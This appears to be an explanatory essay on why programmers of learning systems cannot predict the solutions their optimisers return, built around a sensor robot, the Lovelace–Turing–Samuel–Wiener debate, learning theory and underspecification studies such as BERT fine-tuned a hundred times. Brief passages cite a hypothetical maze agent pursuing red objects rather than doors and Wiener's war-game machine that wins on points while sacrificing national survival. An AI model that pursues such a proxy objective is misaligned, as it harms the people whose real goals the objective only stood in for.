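# Why programmers of learning systems cannot fully predict the solutions their optimisers return

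## What does the programmer write, and what does the optimiser supply?

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs by search. In ordinary programming, a person works out the steps a task requires and writes them down. In machine learning, the person specifies what form the program may take, how to score it, and how to search for one that scores well. A computer then runs the search, usually over far more possibilities than anyone could list, and people use whatever program it ends with. Programs made this way filter spam, label photographs and produce text. Their programmers learn what the search produced only after it ends, and often only in part.

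### A robot with written rules

Take a small wheeled robot that can either drive forward ("go") or stand still ("stop"). It has four sensors, at the front, left, right and back. Each is on when an obstacle is near and off otherwise, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible combinations of readings. A programmer who writes the controller by hand might settle on three rules:

1. If the front sensor is on, stop.
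2. If the left and right sensors are both on, stop, because the gap may be too narrow.
3. Otherwise, go.

The rules cover all sixteen combinations, with the robot stopping in ten and going in six. Someone can point to the line responsible for anything it does. It stops in front of a wall because of rule 1 and between two filing cabinets because of rule 2. It ignores a person walking up behind it because no rule mentions the back sensor. That may be an oversight, but the programmer can find it by reading three lines.

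### The same robot by search

*Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, Cotra's primer for general readers, describes machine learning as a search over programs and illustrates it with Tic-Tac-Toe. Someone who plays too badly to write down a winning strategy can still write a template for strategies, which takes the moves so far and returns a legal next move. A computer can then fill in the template in every possible way and play the resulting strategies against each other to see which wins most often. The same kind of search can find the robot's controller.

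Its template is a table with sixteen rows, one for each combination of readings, and each row has a blank for one of two actions. There are therefore 2^16 = 65,536 ways to fill in the table. The set of all programs that a template allows is called the *hypothesis class*. Manfredi's *Lecture 9* (2022) gives the same number for the possible functions of four on/off inputs. The class grows rapidly with more inputs. The National University of Singapore's lecture notes for *CS 3243* (2004) give 18,446,744,073,709,551,616 functions for six.

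An operator then steers the robot around an office by remote control for an afternoon, while a recorder stores the four readings and the operator's choice at 250 moments. The programmer sets aside fifty of these recordings and uses the other 200 for the search. The *objective* is the numerical score used to compare candidates, in this case the number of those 200 recordings on which a candidate's action matches the operator's. The *optimiser* is the procedure that searches the hypothesis class for a candidate that scores well. With only 65,536 candidates, it can simply score every one and keep the best. That takes about 13 million comparisons, which is little work for a laptop. The candidate it keeps is the *returned solution*, which goes into the robot.

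The programmer wrote the template, the objective and the search procedure, and the operator supplied the examples. Nobody wrote the sixteen actions in the returned table, though the operator in effect chose those for the sensor combinations that came up during the afternoon, since a table that matches every recording has to stop wherever the operator stopped. If nothing ever came up behind the robot, the eight rows with the back sensor on have no effect on the score, and more than one table ties for first place. Which one is returned then depends on a trivial detail, such as the order in which the search tries its candidates.

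In *A Few Useful Things to Know About Machine Learning*, Domingos (2012) makes the same point about learning methods in general. He sorts the thousands of available methods by three components: representation, which fixes the hypothesis class; evaluation, which is the objective; and optimisation. He adds that the choice of optimiser helps determine the result when more than one candidate is best under the objective.

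The programmer has the firmest control over representation, because no search can return a candidate from outside the hypothesis class. The programmer knows before any training that this robot will never turn left, since no row of the table includes that option. The same restriction can also exclude useful solutions. One of the narrower templates that Manfredi lists is the simple conjunction, which for the robot would be "stop when all of the following sensors are on". Only sixteen such controllers exist, so the search is tiny. But the three hand-written rules are not among them, because they stop the robot for a wall ahead *or* for a narrow gap, so no amount of data would lead the search to them.

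UC Irvine ML Repository's *Wall-Following Robot Navigation Data* (2010) holds 5,456 examples from a real robot that circled a room along the wall, using a ring of 24 ultrasound sensors. The repository also offers a simplified version with four distances (front, left, right and back). According to OpenML, another public archive of datasets, a linear classifier (one that adds up weighted inputs and compares the sum with a threshold) cannot learn to steer this robot without collisions, but a neural network with several layers can.

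### From a table to a neural network

A table with a row for every situation is hopeless once the input is a camera image. The usual way out is a formula with adjustable numbers, the *parameters*, each setting of which picks out one candidate from the hypothesis class. For the robot a simple formula multiplies each reading (1 for on, 0 for off) by a weight and adds a constant:

score = (w₁ × front) + (w₂ × left) + (w₃ × right) + (w₄ × back) + constant

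The robot stops if the score is zero or more and goes if it is negative. With weights of 2, 1, 1 and 0 and a constant of −2, the formula reproduces the three hand-written rules exactly. A programmer could pick those five numbers by hand, but in machine learning an optimiser picks them. The standard optimiser is *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes all the parameters slightly in the direction that most improves performance on the objective.

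The optimiser starts from a random point. A computer's random numbers come from a fixed calculation that begins with a single number, the *random seed*, and the same seed always gives the same draws. Suppose the draw sets the front weight to −0.3 and the constant to −0.1. In the first example, there was a wall ahead and nothing else near, and the operator stopped. The formula gives −0.3 − 0.1 = −0.4, so a robot with these values would drive into the wall.

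To repair that, gradient descent needs an objective that responds to small changes in the parameters, and a count of matches usually doesn't. So the programmer substitutes a smoother measure, called a *loss*, for the optimiser to lower. The programmer sets the target at +1 for "stop" and −1 for "go", and defines the loss as the square of the gap between score and target. Here the loss is (−0.4 − 1)² = 1.96. The optimiser then works out, for each parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter alone went up a little. This rate is the derivative, 2 × (score − target) × reading. It is −2.8 for both the front weight and the constant (whose "reading" is always 1), and zero for the other three weights, because their sensors were off. The list of these rates is the gradient. The optimiser subtracts a small fraction of each rate, say a tenth, from its parameter, so the front weight and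 the constant both rise by 0.28.

The robot now stops for the wall, but it also stops on a clear road because the constant alone is now positive. The next example, a clear road where the operator kept driving, corrects this but undoes the first lesson. Two rounds through the pair of examples go as follows.

| Step | Example | Front weight | Constant | Wall ahead | Clear road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
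| Start | – | −0.300 | −0.100 | go (wrong) | go |
| 1 | wall: stop | −0.020 | 0.180 | stop | stop (wrong) |
| 2 | clear: go | −0.020 | −0.056 | go (wrong) | go |
| 3 | wall: stop | 0.195 | 0.159 | stop | stop (wrong) |
| 4 | clear: go | 0.195 | −0.073 | stop | go |

After four steps the robot gets both situations right, and nobody chose the number 0.195. The back sensor's weight has not changed, because that sensor was never on. If the seed set that weight to 0.3 and training ended here, the robot would stop on a clear road whenever something came up behind it (0.3 − 0.073 is positive). If the seed set it to −0.3, the robot would drive on.

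A neural network stacks many such formulas. It computes several weighted sums of the inputs, passes each through a simple nonlinear step (for instance, replacing negative values with zero), and feeds the results into another layer of sums. Cotra's smallest example has three inputs, two intermediate sums, two outputs and ten weights. Gradient descent works on a network as it does on the robot's formula, but with more derivatives to calculate. Cotra also cites a theorem that a large enough network can represent virtually any function from one list of numbers to another, given the right weights. The class therefore almost certainly contains the right program, but it also contains enormous numbers of wrong ones, so the programmer can infer much less about the result from the template than from the robot's table.

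The programmer's part can be short. Karpathy's guide *microgpt* (February 2026) presents a complete small language model, a program that predicts the next character of a text, in 200 lines of the programming language Python. The code loads the data, splits text into symbols, defines the network's template, calculates gradients, and contains the optimiser and the loops that train and run the model. It also fixes the random seed at 42. The model has 4,192 parameters, according to The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), a summary of the project. It trains for 1,000 steps on a list of 32,000 names, and its loss falls from about 3.3 to about 2.37. A loss of 3.3 is what blind guessing among 27 symbols gives (the natural logarithm of 27 is 3.3), and 2.37 corresponds to guessing among roughly eleven. Whatever spelling patterns account for this improvement, the optimiser encoded them in the parameters,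 and none of them appear in Karpathy's code.

Larger systems have even more parameters for each line of code that programmers write. *nanochat* (Willison, 2025) describes another of Karpathy's projects, a chat system with about 8,000 lines of code, including the training code and web page. Commercial models have billions of parameters.

The fifty recordings that the programmer set aside are the *held-out test*, which checks the candidate on examples that came from the same source but played no part in training. This check is needed because a flexible candidate can score perfectly on its training examples by memorising them. Domingos calls testing on the training data the most common mistake among beginners, who then have "the illusion of success". A good result on the fifty recordings is evidence that the robot will cope with more afternoons of the same kind, but it doesn't show how the robot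 will handle obstacles behind it, because the back sensor was off in these recordings too.

### Three kinds of ignorance

People who remark that programmers "don't know" what a learning system will be like may have any of three things in mind.

They may mean that nobody knows which solution training will return. Just before the search starts, the programmer of the table robot does not know which table will win, but she knows how every candidate works, since they all look up a row. She also knows part of what the winning table will do. If the operator stopped at every wall, then every table with a perfect score stops at walls, and an exhaustive search will return one of those.

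They may instead mean *opacity*, where nobody understands how the solution works even with every parameter in view. Suppose the programmer trains a network for the four-sensor robot with a thousand intermediate sums and 6,001 parameters in all. The programmer can see which solution came back, because the file is on the disk, and can find out everything it does by trying all sixteen possible inputs. But printing the 6,001 numbers does not explain how they combine to yield those sixteen answers.

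Researchers can sometimes, with effort, understand a solution that they did not specify. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes small language models trained under a constraint that forced most weights to zero. The researchers looked for the part of a model that closes a piece of quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They found a mechanism that nobody had written. It registers the opening mark, skips over the text in between and copies the mark to the end. The mechanism still worked when they removed the rest of the model, and the model failed at the task when they deleted the mechanism's few connections. It is unclear how far the method will scale. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the research paper on this work, reports that keeping such models intelligible beyond tens of millions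 of nonzero parameters remains a challenge.

The third possibility is that nobody knows what the program will do on a given input. This can happen without machine learning. Someone who writes ten lines of code to find the millionth prime number knows which program it is and how it works, but still has to run it to get the answer. With learned systems, the trouble usually lies in inputs that nobody thought to try. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical program that earns a reward for reaching doors in a maze. Every door during training happens to be red, so heading for doors earns the same reward as heading for red things. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the program might head for the doors or for the red objects. A single run in that maze would show which,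 but somebody would first have to think of testing blue doors.

### How this differs from a bug

Hand-written programs also surprise the people who write them. When the robot with the three rules enters a doorway, both side sensors come on and rule 2 stops it. While it stands still its readings stay the same, so it remains in the doorway until the battery runs out. Each rule looked sensible on its own, and the programmer knew what rule 2 would make the robot do, but she didn't foresee that it would leave the robot stuck in a doorway. Such failures can be very hard to track down in a large program written by many people, but they can be traced to a line that somebody wrote.

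The robot in the table of training steps whose back weight is 0.3 halts on a clear road when a person walks up behind it. The programmer can partly trace this too, since she wrote the code that multiplies and adds, and it runs as intended. But nobody wrote a line that makes the robot stop for things behind it, and nobody chose 0.3. The seed set that number, and training left it unchanged. This differs from the doorway case, where someone had specified the step but nobody foresaw its effect. OpenAI says of its own practice, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

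The repairs therefore differ. For the doorway, the programmer rewrites rule 2. In a formula with five parameters, she could also set the back weight to zero by hand. In a network with thousands or billions of parameters, there is usually no single number to correct, so she changes what she wrote or collected, for example by adding recordings with people behind the robot or altering the objective, and trains again. The new solution may differ from the old one in places she did not want to change.

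Many products contain both kinds of program. In most self-driving cars, Cotra notes, a neural network identifies the objects in view, while other algorithms predict their movements and plan the route. Programmers also write the training code by hand, and it can have ordinary bugs. If a programmer swaps the targets for "stop" and "go" by mistake, the robot will reliably learn to drive at walls. She can find and correct the faulty line, although she never wrote the weights that steer the robot into the wall.

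## Does a computer do only what it is programmed to do?

If a computer does only what people order it to do, it seems to follow that whoever gave the orders knows what it will do. This objection goes back to 1843, when the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. To guard readers against exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". She did not write "only", but most readers have taken her to mean it.

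Lovelace did not draw that conclusion. In another note she points out that the engine can solve a formula nobody has already worked out, provided somebody knows the series of operations. One of her examples was the Moon's motion. Astronomers had calculated about 295 numbers describing its irregularities, and their results agreed exactly on only 101 of them. She expected the engine to eliminate the calculation errors. The people instructing it would have known every operation but still needed to run the engine to learn the answers, like the programmer looking for the millionth prime.

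### Turing's replies

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) took up Lovelace's objection in his paper on whether machines can think. He dealt briefly with the claim that a machine can never do anything really new, then turned to what he considered a better version, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him "with great frequency", which he put down to his own haste. He would assume that the voltage was the same at two points in a circuit, forget the assumption, and then find that the experiment came out differently.

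Turing's paper has a better example than his own surprises, some of which a critic could fairly blame on carelessness. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the reply to a number they had not tried. Turing could work out the reply because he had the program, but someone who saw only the answers could not, even though the program used just 1,000 units of storage and involved no learning.

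Turing guessed that a program able to pass for a human in conversation would need at most about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits a day, so he estimated that sixty people might finish the program in fifty years if they discarded none of their work (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 is about 1.1 billion). He proposed instead writing a much simpler program, comparable to a child's mind, and then educating it. He described learning as a search for a form of behaviour that will satisfy the teacher.

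Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but might still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computation, in which the user aims for a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment, though he added that even there, getting one took a struggle.

### What Samuel wrote and what his program adjusted

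Turing had taught one "child machine" a few things, but by a method he thought too unorthodox to count as a success. Arthur Samuel of IBM got much further with checkers (draughts). His July 1959 paper is detailed enough to show which parts of the program he wrote and which he left open.

Samuel programmed the rules of checkers, a routine that looks several moves ahead, and the assumption that each side will choose its best move. The program cannot look ahead to the end of the game. By Samuel's estimate, exploring every possibility would involve about 10^40 choices of moves and take 10^21 centuries on a machine far faster than his. The program must therefore score the unfinished positions where it stops looking. The score is a weighted sum, like the robot's formula. Samuel supplied a list of 38 quantities that might matter. Many were loosely based on what checkers experts look for, and he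 had found others more or less by accident, such as a measure of how far the pieces spread out from one of the board's diagonals.

The program used sixteen of these quantities at a time. It selected the sixteen, set whether each counted for or against a position, and set their weights. There are about 22 billion ways to pick sixteen items from a list of 38, without counting the possible signs and weights.

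After each move, the program compared the score it had previously given the position with a new score based on looking further ahead. If the new score was better, the program gave more weight to the quantities that had counted in the position's favour and less to those that had counted against it. The quantity with the weakest record received a mark, and a quantity with eight marks moved to the bottom of the reserve list. The program mostly practised against a second version of itself whose weights stayed fixed during a game. When the learning version won, the program copied its weights to the other version.

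Samuel did not let the program change one part of its scoring, which always counted having more pieces than the opponent as good. If he had reversed the sign, he noted, the program would have learned to play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, better and better. Without any fixed item, it might have based its scores on quantities that never change, such as the number of squares on the board, which would have made the scores consistent but useless for choosing a move.

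During the first 28 games, at least twenty different quantities had the largest weight at some point, and two of them had it again later with their signs reversed. The program played extremely badly for seven games. By the end of the series it was approaching the standard of "a better-than-average player", but it still had not learned to win with two kings against one when the lone king was in a double corner.

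Samuel could read the program's leading quantities and their standing, which it printed at regular intervals, so opacity was hardly an issue. But he could not have written this list before the games began. His abstract describes the correct signs and weights as "unknown and unspecified".

### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He thought that programs like Samuel's disproved the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". His main example was checkers. He reported that after ten to twenty hours of play and instruction, the machines were markedly better at the game than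 the person who had programmed them. He accepted that the list of factors they used was fixed, but he saw originality in their tactics and even in the weights on those factors.

This account of the program's play was generous. Some fairly good amateurs who faced it partway through the first series agreed that it was "tricky but beatable", and the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* calls the program a monumental achievement that never lived up to its billing. But Wiener's argument doesn't depend on how well the program played. He granted that people might eventually understand the behaviour of any machine they could build. His main worry was that a machine works much faster than its designers can think, so they might understand what it was doing only after it had finished, when they could no longer intervene.

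Samuel published a refutation in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its main argument. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. He never changed his mind, and in comments sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) accused Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and complained about people who blame the computer for human failings.

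Samuel built Wiener's best example but rejected the lesson Wiener took from it, because the two men were addressing different questions. Samuel was writing about where a machine's purposes come from, while Wiener was writing about whether people would understand its behaviour in time to control it. The phrase about subsidiary intentions covers everything the checkers program did. Samuel wrote a rule for changing the weights and the machine followed it, so he could fairly say that it had done nothing except by his instructions. Wiener could still fairly say that the designer had not known the weights or foreseen the tactics.

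### Two meanings of "programmed"

"A computer does only what it is programmed to do" is true if it means that the computer executes only the instructions people gave it. Barring hardware faults, it runs the training code exactly as written, and later does the same with the code that runs the returned solution.

The claim that a computer does only what it is programmed to do is false if it means that somebody wrote an instruction for each thing the computer does. No line in Samuel's code specified the weights his program ended up with, just as no line in the robot's code specified that it should stop for people behind it.

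Turing argued that a machine can learn while the rules by which it operates stay fixed, because learning changes only lesser rules that hold temporarily. This resolved an apparent paradox, since the operating rules are supposed to describe everything the machine will ever do and learning seems to require changing them. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. The Constitution sets out how Congress makes laws and stays in place while those laws change, so someone who knows it still has to look up this year's tax rates.

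A defender of Lovelace can reply that the programmers supplied the solution's behaviour because they supplied the training code, the data and the random seed, which together determine the solution. This is true only in the sense that anyone who states the rules of arithmetic has supplied the millionth prime. Turing thought that philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to the mistake behind this reply, which is to assume that a mind that knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences.

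Halpern defends Lovelace at length in an essay written for The American Scholar around 2020. He reads her sentence as claiming both that a computer can do only what people know how to order and that it can do *all* that they know how to order. He thinks the "all" explains why computers keep performing feats that look like thought without thinking. He also accuses Turing of exploiting the absence of "only" from her sentence. That accusation is hard to reconcile with Turing's text, in which he restates her view with "only" added and argues that she had no evidence of machines that could learn.

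Halpern largely accepts that programmers cannot predict what these systems will do. If a designer puts enough layers of processing between what a robot detects and what it does, he writes, it may become impossible to foresee how the robot will handle a particular situation. He also says that nobody knows what a trained cat detector responds to. It might be a single pixel in the upper right corner that happened to be on in every picture of a cat. He expects researchers to find out, after which the detector will seem like just more software. He may be right, but they will find out after the training. He mainly objects to the claims that computers think, or that a robot rather than its programmer or commander could be to blame for a death. Someone can agree with him on both points and still be unable to predict what a search will return.

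People still say that a computer does only what it is programmed to do. Hulick (2022), in *How to Help People Understand AI*, says this of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. She compares Watson to a toaster, which cannot suddenly decide to freeze bread. The comparison is reasonable for children who worry about robots coming to life. It is less helpful for predicting what a trained system will do, because people design everything that a toaster does. Later in the same article, Hulick describes a program used in American courts that was far more likely to wrongly predict reoffending when the defendant was black, though presumably nobody designed it to do this.

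### Does the ignorance come with the method?

So far the examples show that programmers of learning systems often don't know what they will get. There is also a short argument that they could hardly be in any other position:

1. People use a search when they cannot write the solution down themselves.
2. Anyone who knew the solution could write it down.
3. So people who use a search do not know the solution when the search begins.
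4. They can learn what it is only from the search.

Almost everyone can recognise a cat, but almost nobody can write down how. People know which pictures have cats in them, but they don't know a sequence of steps that would sort the pictures. The optimiser has to supply those steps.

The first premise is false as a general claim, because people also use searches to save themselves work. Samuel hoped that learning would remove the need for much "time-consuming and costly" programming, and Turing complained that the sixty workers would take too long. The premise does fit Cotra's Tic-Tac-Toe player, who is too weak to write a winning strategy. It also fits Samuel in part, since he wrote that apparently no one knew enough about checkers to draw up a proper list of quantities.

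In some of these cases the programmer could easily have foreseen the answer. To illustrate searching, Turing asks for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A computer can try 51, then 52, and so on until one works. But the number has to be a square, and there are only seven squares in that range: 64, 81, 100, 121, 144, 169 and 196. The programmer can quickly check these by hand and find that only 81 works, since 8 + 1 = 9 and 9 × 9 = 81. The robot's formula is another such case, because the programmer could have chosen its five numbers by hand. The same is true of any problem whose solution she can calculate without a search.

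The premise should therefore say that people *have not* written the solution down, rather than that they cannot. The conclusion is then only that programmers who search do not know what they will get, though some of them could have found out by doing the work. How much this matters depends on the amount of work. The seven squares take a minute. Turing's conversational program would take one person 3,000 years, assuming that person knew what to write. For a network with billions of parameters, nobody knows how to choose the numbers by hand, so the difference between "have not" and "cannot" has little practical importance.

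A second limit of the argument is that it concerns whether someone knows *a* solution, not whether they know which solution the search will return. Suppose the robot's operator strictly follows the three hand-written rules, and the programmer knows this. She can write down a perfect solution before training starts, so the argument doesn't apply to her. But if nothing came up behind the robot that afternoon, she still can't tell from the recordings which of the tied tables the search will return. A programmer who could never have written the solution may also know a good deal about it in advance, such as that it will make the robot stop at walls.

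### Predicting the win without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, illustrates this partial knowledge with chess. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky cannot predict Kasparov's moves, and he is too weak a player to tell the two men apart by how they play. He can only guess the strongest move he can find, and he would make the same guess for either man. His belief that Kasparov is better therefore consists in expecting him to win, rather than in expecting different moves from him.

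A weaker chess player can predict that Kasparov will win without being able to predict all his moves, because anyone who could predict every move could play those moves and would be as strong as Kasparov. The same is true of programmers whose programs play better than they do. AlphaGo's Move 37 in the game of Go later became the famous example.

Some readers who discussed *Belief in Intelligence* on the LessWrong forum raised the example of a pinball machine. Anyone can predict that the ball will end up at the bottom and nobody can predict its path, though gravity is not intelligent. This is a fair objection if the aim is to define intelligence, but it is more of a help to someone about to train a system, because gradient descent resembles the ball more than it resembles Kasparov. The programmer expects the loss to fall but does not know which parameters will result. One reader added that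 the ball might get stuck partway down, and Samuel had the same problem with his program. It could become trapped at settings that no small change would improve, so after a set number of defeats, usually three, it made a drastic change to its own weights to escape.

Someone can correctly predict that a system will succeed without knowing what it will do in a particular situation. Samuel could reasonably expect his program to improve at checkers, but he could not infer from that how it would play the endgame with two kings against one. Yudkowsky can also base his prediction on Kasparov's record. A system that nobody has trained yet has no record, so any forecast has to be based on how similar systems turned out.

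The larger difficulty is that chess suits this kind of prediction unusually well. Its rules define winning completely and rule out every illegitimate way to win. Someone who predicts that Kasparov will win has predicted what his supporters care about, because they have no reason to mind which legal moves he plays. Samuel chose checkers partly because it has a definite goal and known rules, and he remarked that many economically important problems lack such rules.

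Outside games, the objective is usually a stand-in for what people want, so how a machine achieves it matters a great deal. Someone can correctly predict that the machine will achieve its objective and still not foresee the harm it will do. Wiener imagined a bottle factory that a machine runs for maximum productivity. The machine would predictably make a great many bottles, but the owner might go bankrupt before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for victory in the game differ from what the country really wants, he wrote, the machine may well find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything else, including national survival.

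## Why do the objective and the data leave several solutions open?

### Counting the controllers that fit

Suppose ten of the four-sensor robot's sixteen combinations of readings come up while the operator drives, and the operator reacts to each one the same way every time. The recordings then determine ten rows of the robot's table. The other six rows can each hold either action, so 2^6 = 64 of the 65,536 possible tables match every recording. Robots using these 64 tables would behave differently only in the six situations that were not recorded.

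The held-out test rules out none of the 64 tables, because its recordings come from the same ten situations and every table gets full marks on them too.

If the programmer knows nothing else about the robot's job, she can do no better than guess, because for each of the six remaining rows, 32 of the 64 tables have the robot stop and 32 have it go. Any of the 64 tables could be the correct one. Averaged over those possibilities, whichever table she picks gets three of the six rows right. It gets all six right in one case and all six wrong in another.

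The *no-free-lunch theorem* generalises this result. *Limitations*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, gives a version that compares any two predictors, A and B, across all the functions that agree with the training examples. A does better than B on unseen examples for exactly as many of those functions as B does better than A, even if B is a random choice or the worst predictor on the training examples. The textbook introduces the topic with the philosopher David Hume's argument, from 1739–40, that however often people have seen two things go together, they have no reason to infer anything about cases beyond their experience.

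The theorem treats every way of filling in the blank rows as equally likely. Learning is still possible when some ways are more likely than others. For example, someone who knows what an office is would expect that if a robot should stop for a wall, it should still stop when there is also a person behind. That expectation is probably right, but it isn't in the recordings. Poole and Mackworth conclude that nobody can learn from data alone, and that every learning method needs a bias towards some of the hypotheses that fit the data.

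The most common bias is towards the simplest hypothesis, but simplicity depends on how people describe the situation. For example, no weighted sum of the robot's four sensor readings can express the rule "stop when an odd number of sensors are on". If an engineer rewired the robot so that one input indicated whether the number was odd, the same rule would need only that input. The textbook gives an example with three variables and two descriptions, in which rules that are simple in one description look complicated in the other. Optimisers also have biases that nobody wrote down, so in practice they do not pick among the fitting candidates at random.

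### What learning theory guarantees

Trained programs usually do well on new examples, even when training leaves a tie like the one among the 64 controllers. Learning theory explains this by weighting each mistake by how often the situation arises. A situation that never came up in a large random sample is probably rare, so a robot that handles it wrongly will probably not do so often.

*Lecture-06*, a set of notes from the Indian Institute of Science, contains the standard theorem. It applies when the hypothesis class is finite and includes a correct controller, when the training examples are independent random draws, and when the robot will later meet situations from the same source. The optimiser may return any controller that matches all the examples. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, that controller's error rate is then at most ε, provided that the number of examples m satisfies

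m ≥ (ln |H| + ln (1/δ)) / ε

where |H| is the number of candidates in the hypothesis class and ln is the natural logarithm. For the robot, |H| is 65,536. If the programmer wants to be 95% sure (δ = 0.05) that the robot errs at most one time in ten (ε = 0.1), she needs (11.09 + 3.00) / 0.1, or 141 examples.

The proof is short. A controller that errs more than one time in ten has a chance below 0.9 of matching a random example, and a chance below 0.9^141 of matching all 141. There are at most 65,536 such controllers, so the chance that even one of them survives is below 65,536 × 0.9^141, which is about 2.3%. (The formula rounds in the cautious direction, and 134 examples would in fact do.)

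The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. A robot with six sensors has more than 18 quintillion possible tables but needs only 474 examples for the same guarantee. However, the guarantee requires independent examples. Two recordings from the same second of driving are nearly identical, so 200 recordings from one afternoon may provide far less information than 200 random draws.

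Suppose the building has a narrow landing at the top of a staircase, with walls on both sides, a door behind and a drop in front. The left, right and back sensors are on, and the front one is off because it detects only obstacles. The robot should stop there. If it spends 1% of its time on the landing, the probability that none of the 141 examples comes from there is 0.99^141, or about 24%. If none does, the recordings don't determine the table's row for the landing, and some tables that fit the recordings perfectly would send the robot down the stairs.

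A robot can take either action on the landing and still satisfy the guarantee. If it drives off the edge but is right everywhere else, its error rate is 1%, well under the permitted 10%. The theorem limits the average error, in which a fall down the stairs counts the same as a needless stop in a corridor, but does not determine which controller the optimiser returns.

If the programmer wants an error rate of at most 0.5%, the formula requires 2,818 examples, which would almost certainly rule out a controller that fails on the landing. But this works only if the landing turns up in training about as often as it will in use. If the operator sensibly keeps the robot away from the stairs, the landing never appears in the recordings, and no number of them will determine what the controller does there.

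Neural networks with different parameters can behave identically. In the network with a thousand intermediate sums, swapping any two of the sums, along with their weights, leaves every output the same. A new random seed will almost always produce different parameters, but this matters only if the robot does something different as a result.

### Candidates that nearly tie

Real data contain mistakes, so a perfect score is often out of reach and several candidates come close to the best one. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) describes the *Rashomon set* as all the models in a class whose loss or error falls below a chosen threshold. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime. For the robot, the set might be every table that disagrees with the operator on at most two of the 200 recordings.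 If two of the ten situations each came up only once, the tables can also differ on those two rows, and the set grows from 64 tables to 256.

Teney and colleagues distinguish two consequences. Models in the set may give conflicting answers on examples like those in training, which researchers call *predictive multiplicity*. They may also behave differently on examples from elsewhere, which is *underspecification*. For instance, a classifier trained on photographs that mostly show cars in cities and birds in the countryside can label pictures by the shape of the object or by the background. Both methods do well on held-out pictures from the same collection, so the programmer needs a picture that breaks the pattern, such as a bird in a street, to find out which method the classifier uses.

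*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with only two parameters. A standard model of an epidemic uses the rate at which infected people pass on a disease, β, and the average number of days they stay infectious, D. In the early weeks, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D per day. Early case counts can therefore be used to estimate β − 1/D, but not β and D separately.

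Suppose the counts grow at 0.1 per day. Then β = 0.3 and D = 5 fit the data, because 0.3 − 1/5 = 0.1, and so do β = 0.15 and D = 20, because 0.15 − 1/20 = 0.1. The epidemic peaks with about 6% of the population infected under the first pair and about 30% under the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early data by gradient descent. The starting value of D determined which forecast the optimiser returned, and some forecasts that fitted the data equally well had peaks that were orders of magnitude apart, even though the model was exactly right and the optimiser worked properly. Epidemiologists resolve the ambiguity with outside information, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus.

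Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of misleading data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink with which doctors had marked suspicious lesions. Using the ink improved the score, so every well-trained copy should have the same fault. With underspecification, copies that score equally well differ in their faults. Researchers can look for it by training the same system repeatedly, changing only the random seed, and comparing the results.

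### One recipe, a hundred runs

The best-known experiment of this kind used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) *fine-tuned* BERT 100 times, meaning that they trained the existing model further on a particular task. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 runs began with the same copy of BERT and used the same examples, differing only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer that produces the answer.

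On the held-out test, the 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the examples. Out of 9,815 examples, all the models got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentence pairs that expose a shortcut. In ordinary examples, if every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the first usually implies the second. A model can therefore score well by checking for shared words and ignoring their order. The shortcut fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with the subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some models apparently relied entirely on the shortcut, while others made at least some use of word order.

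Performance on the special sentences was still reasonably consistent across models in five of the six broad categories. Nearly all the variation came from the sixth, sentences that share their words but mean different things, where accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. The training examples gave little evidence about how to handle such sentences, and the models handled them differently.

A later analysis suggests that these models had settled into different kinds of solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes work by Juneja and colleagues on the same 100 models. They grouped the models by whether one could be gradually changed into another without the loss rising much along the way. The groups almost matched the split between models that used syntax and models that used the shortcut. Researchers picture the two groups as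 lying in separate valleys of a landscape, with each training run descending into one of them.

### Vision, medicine and stereotypes

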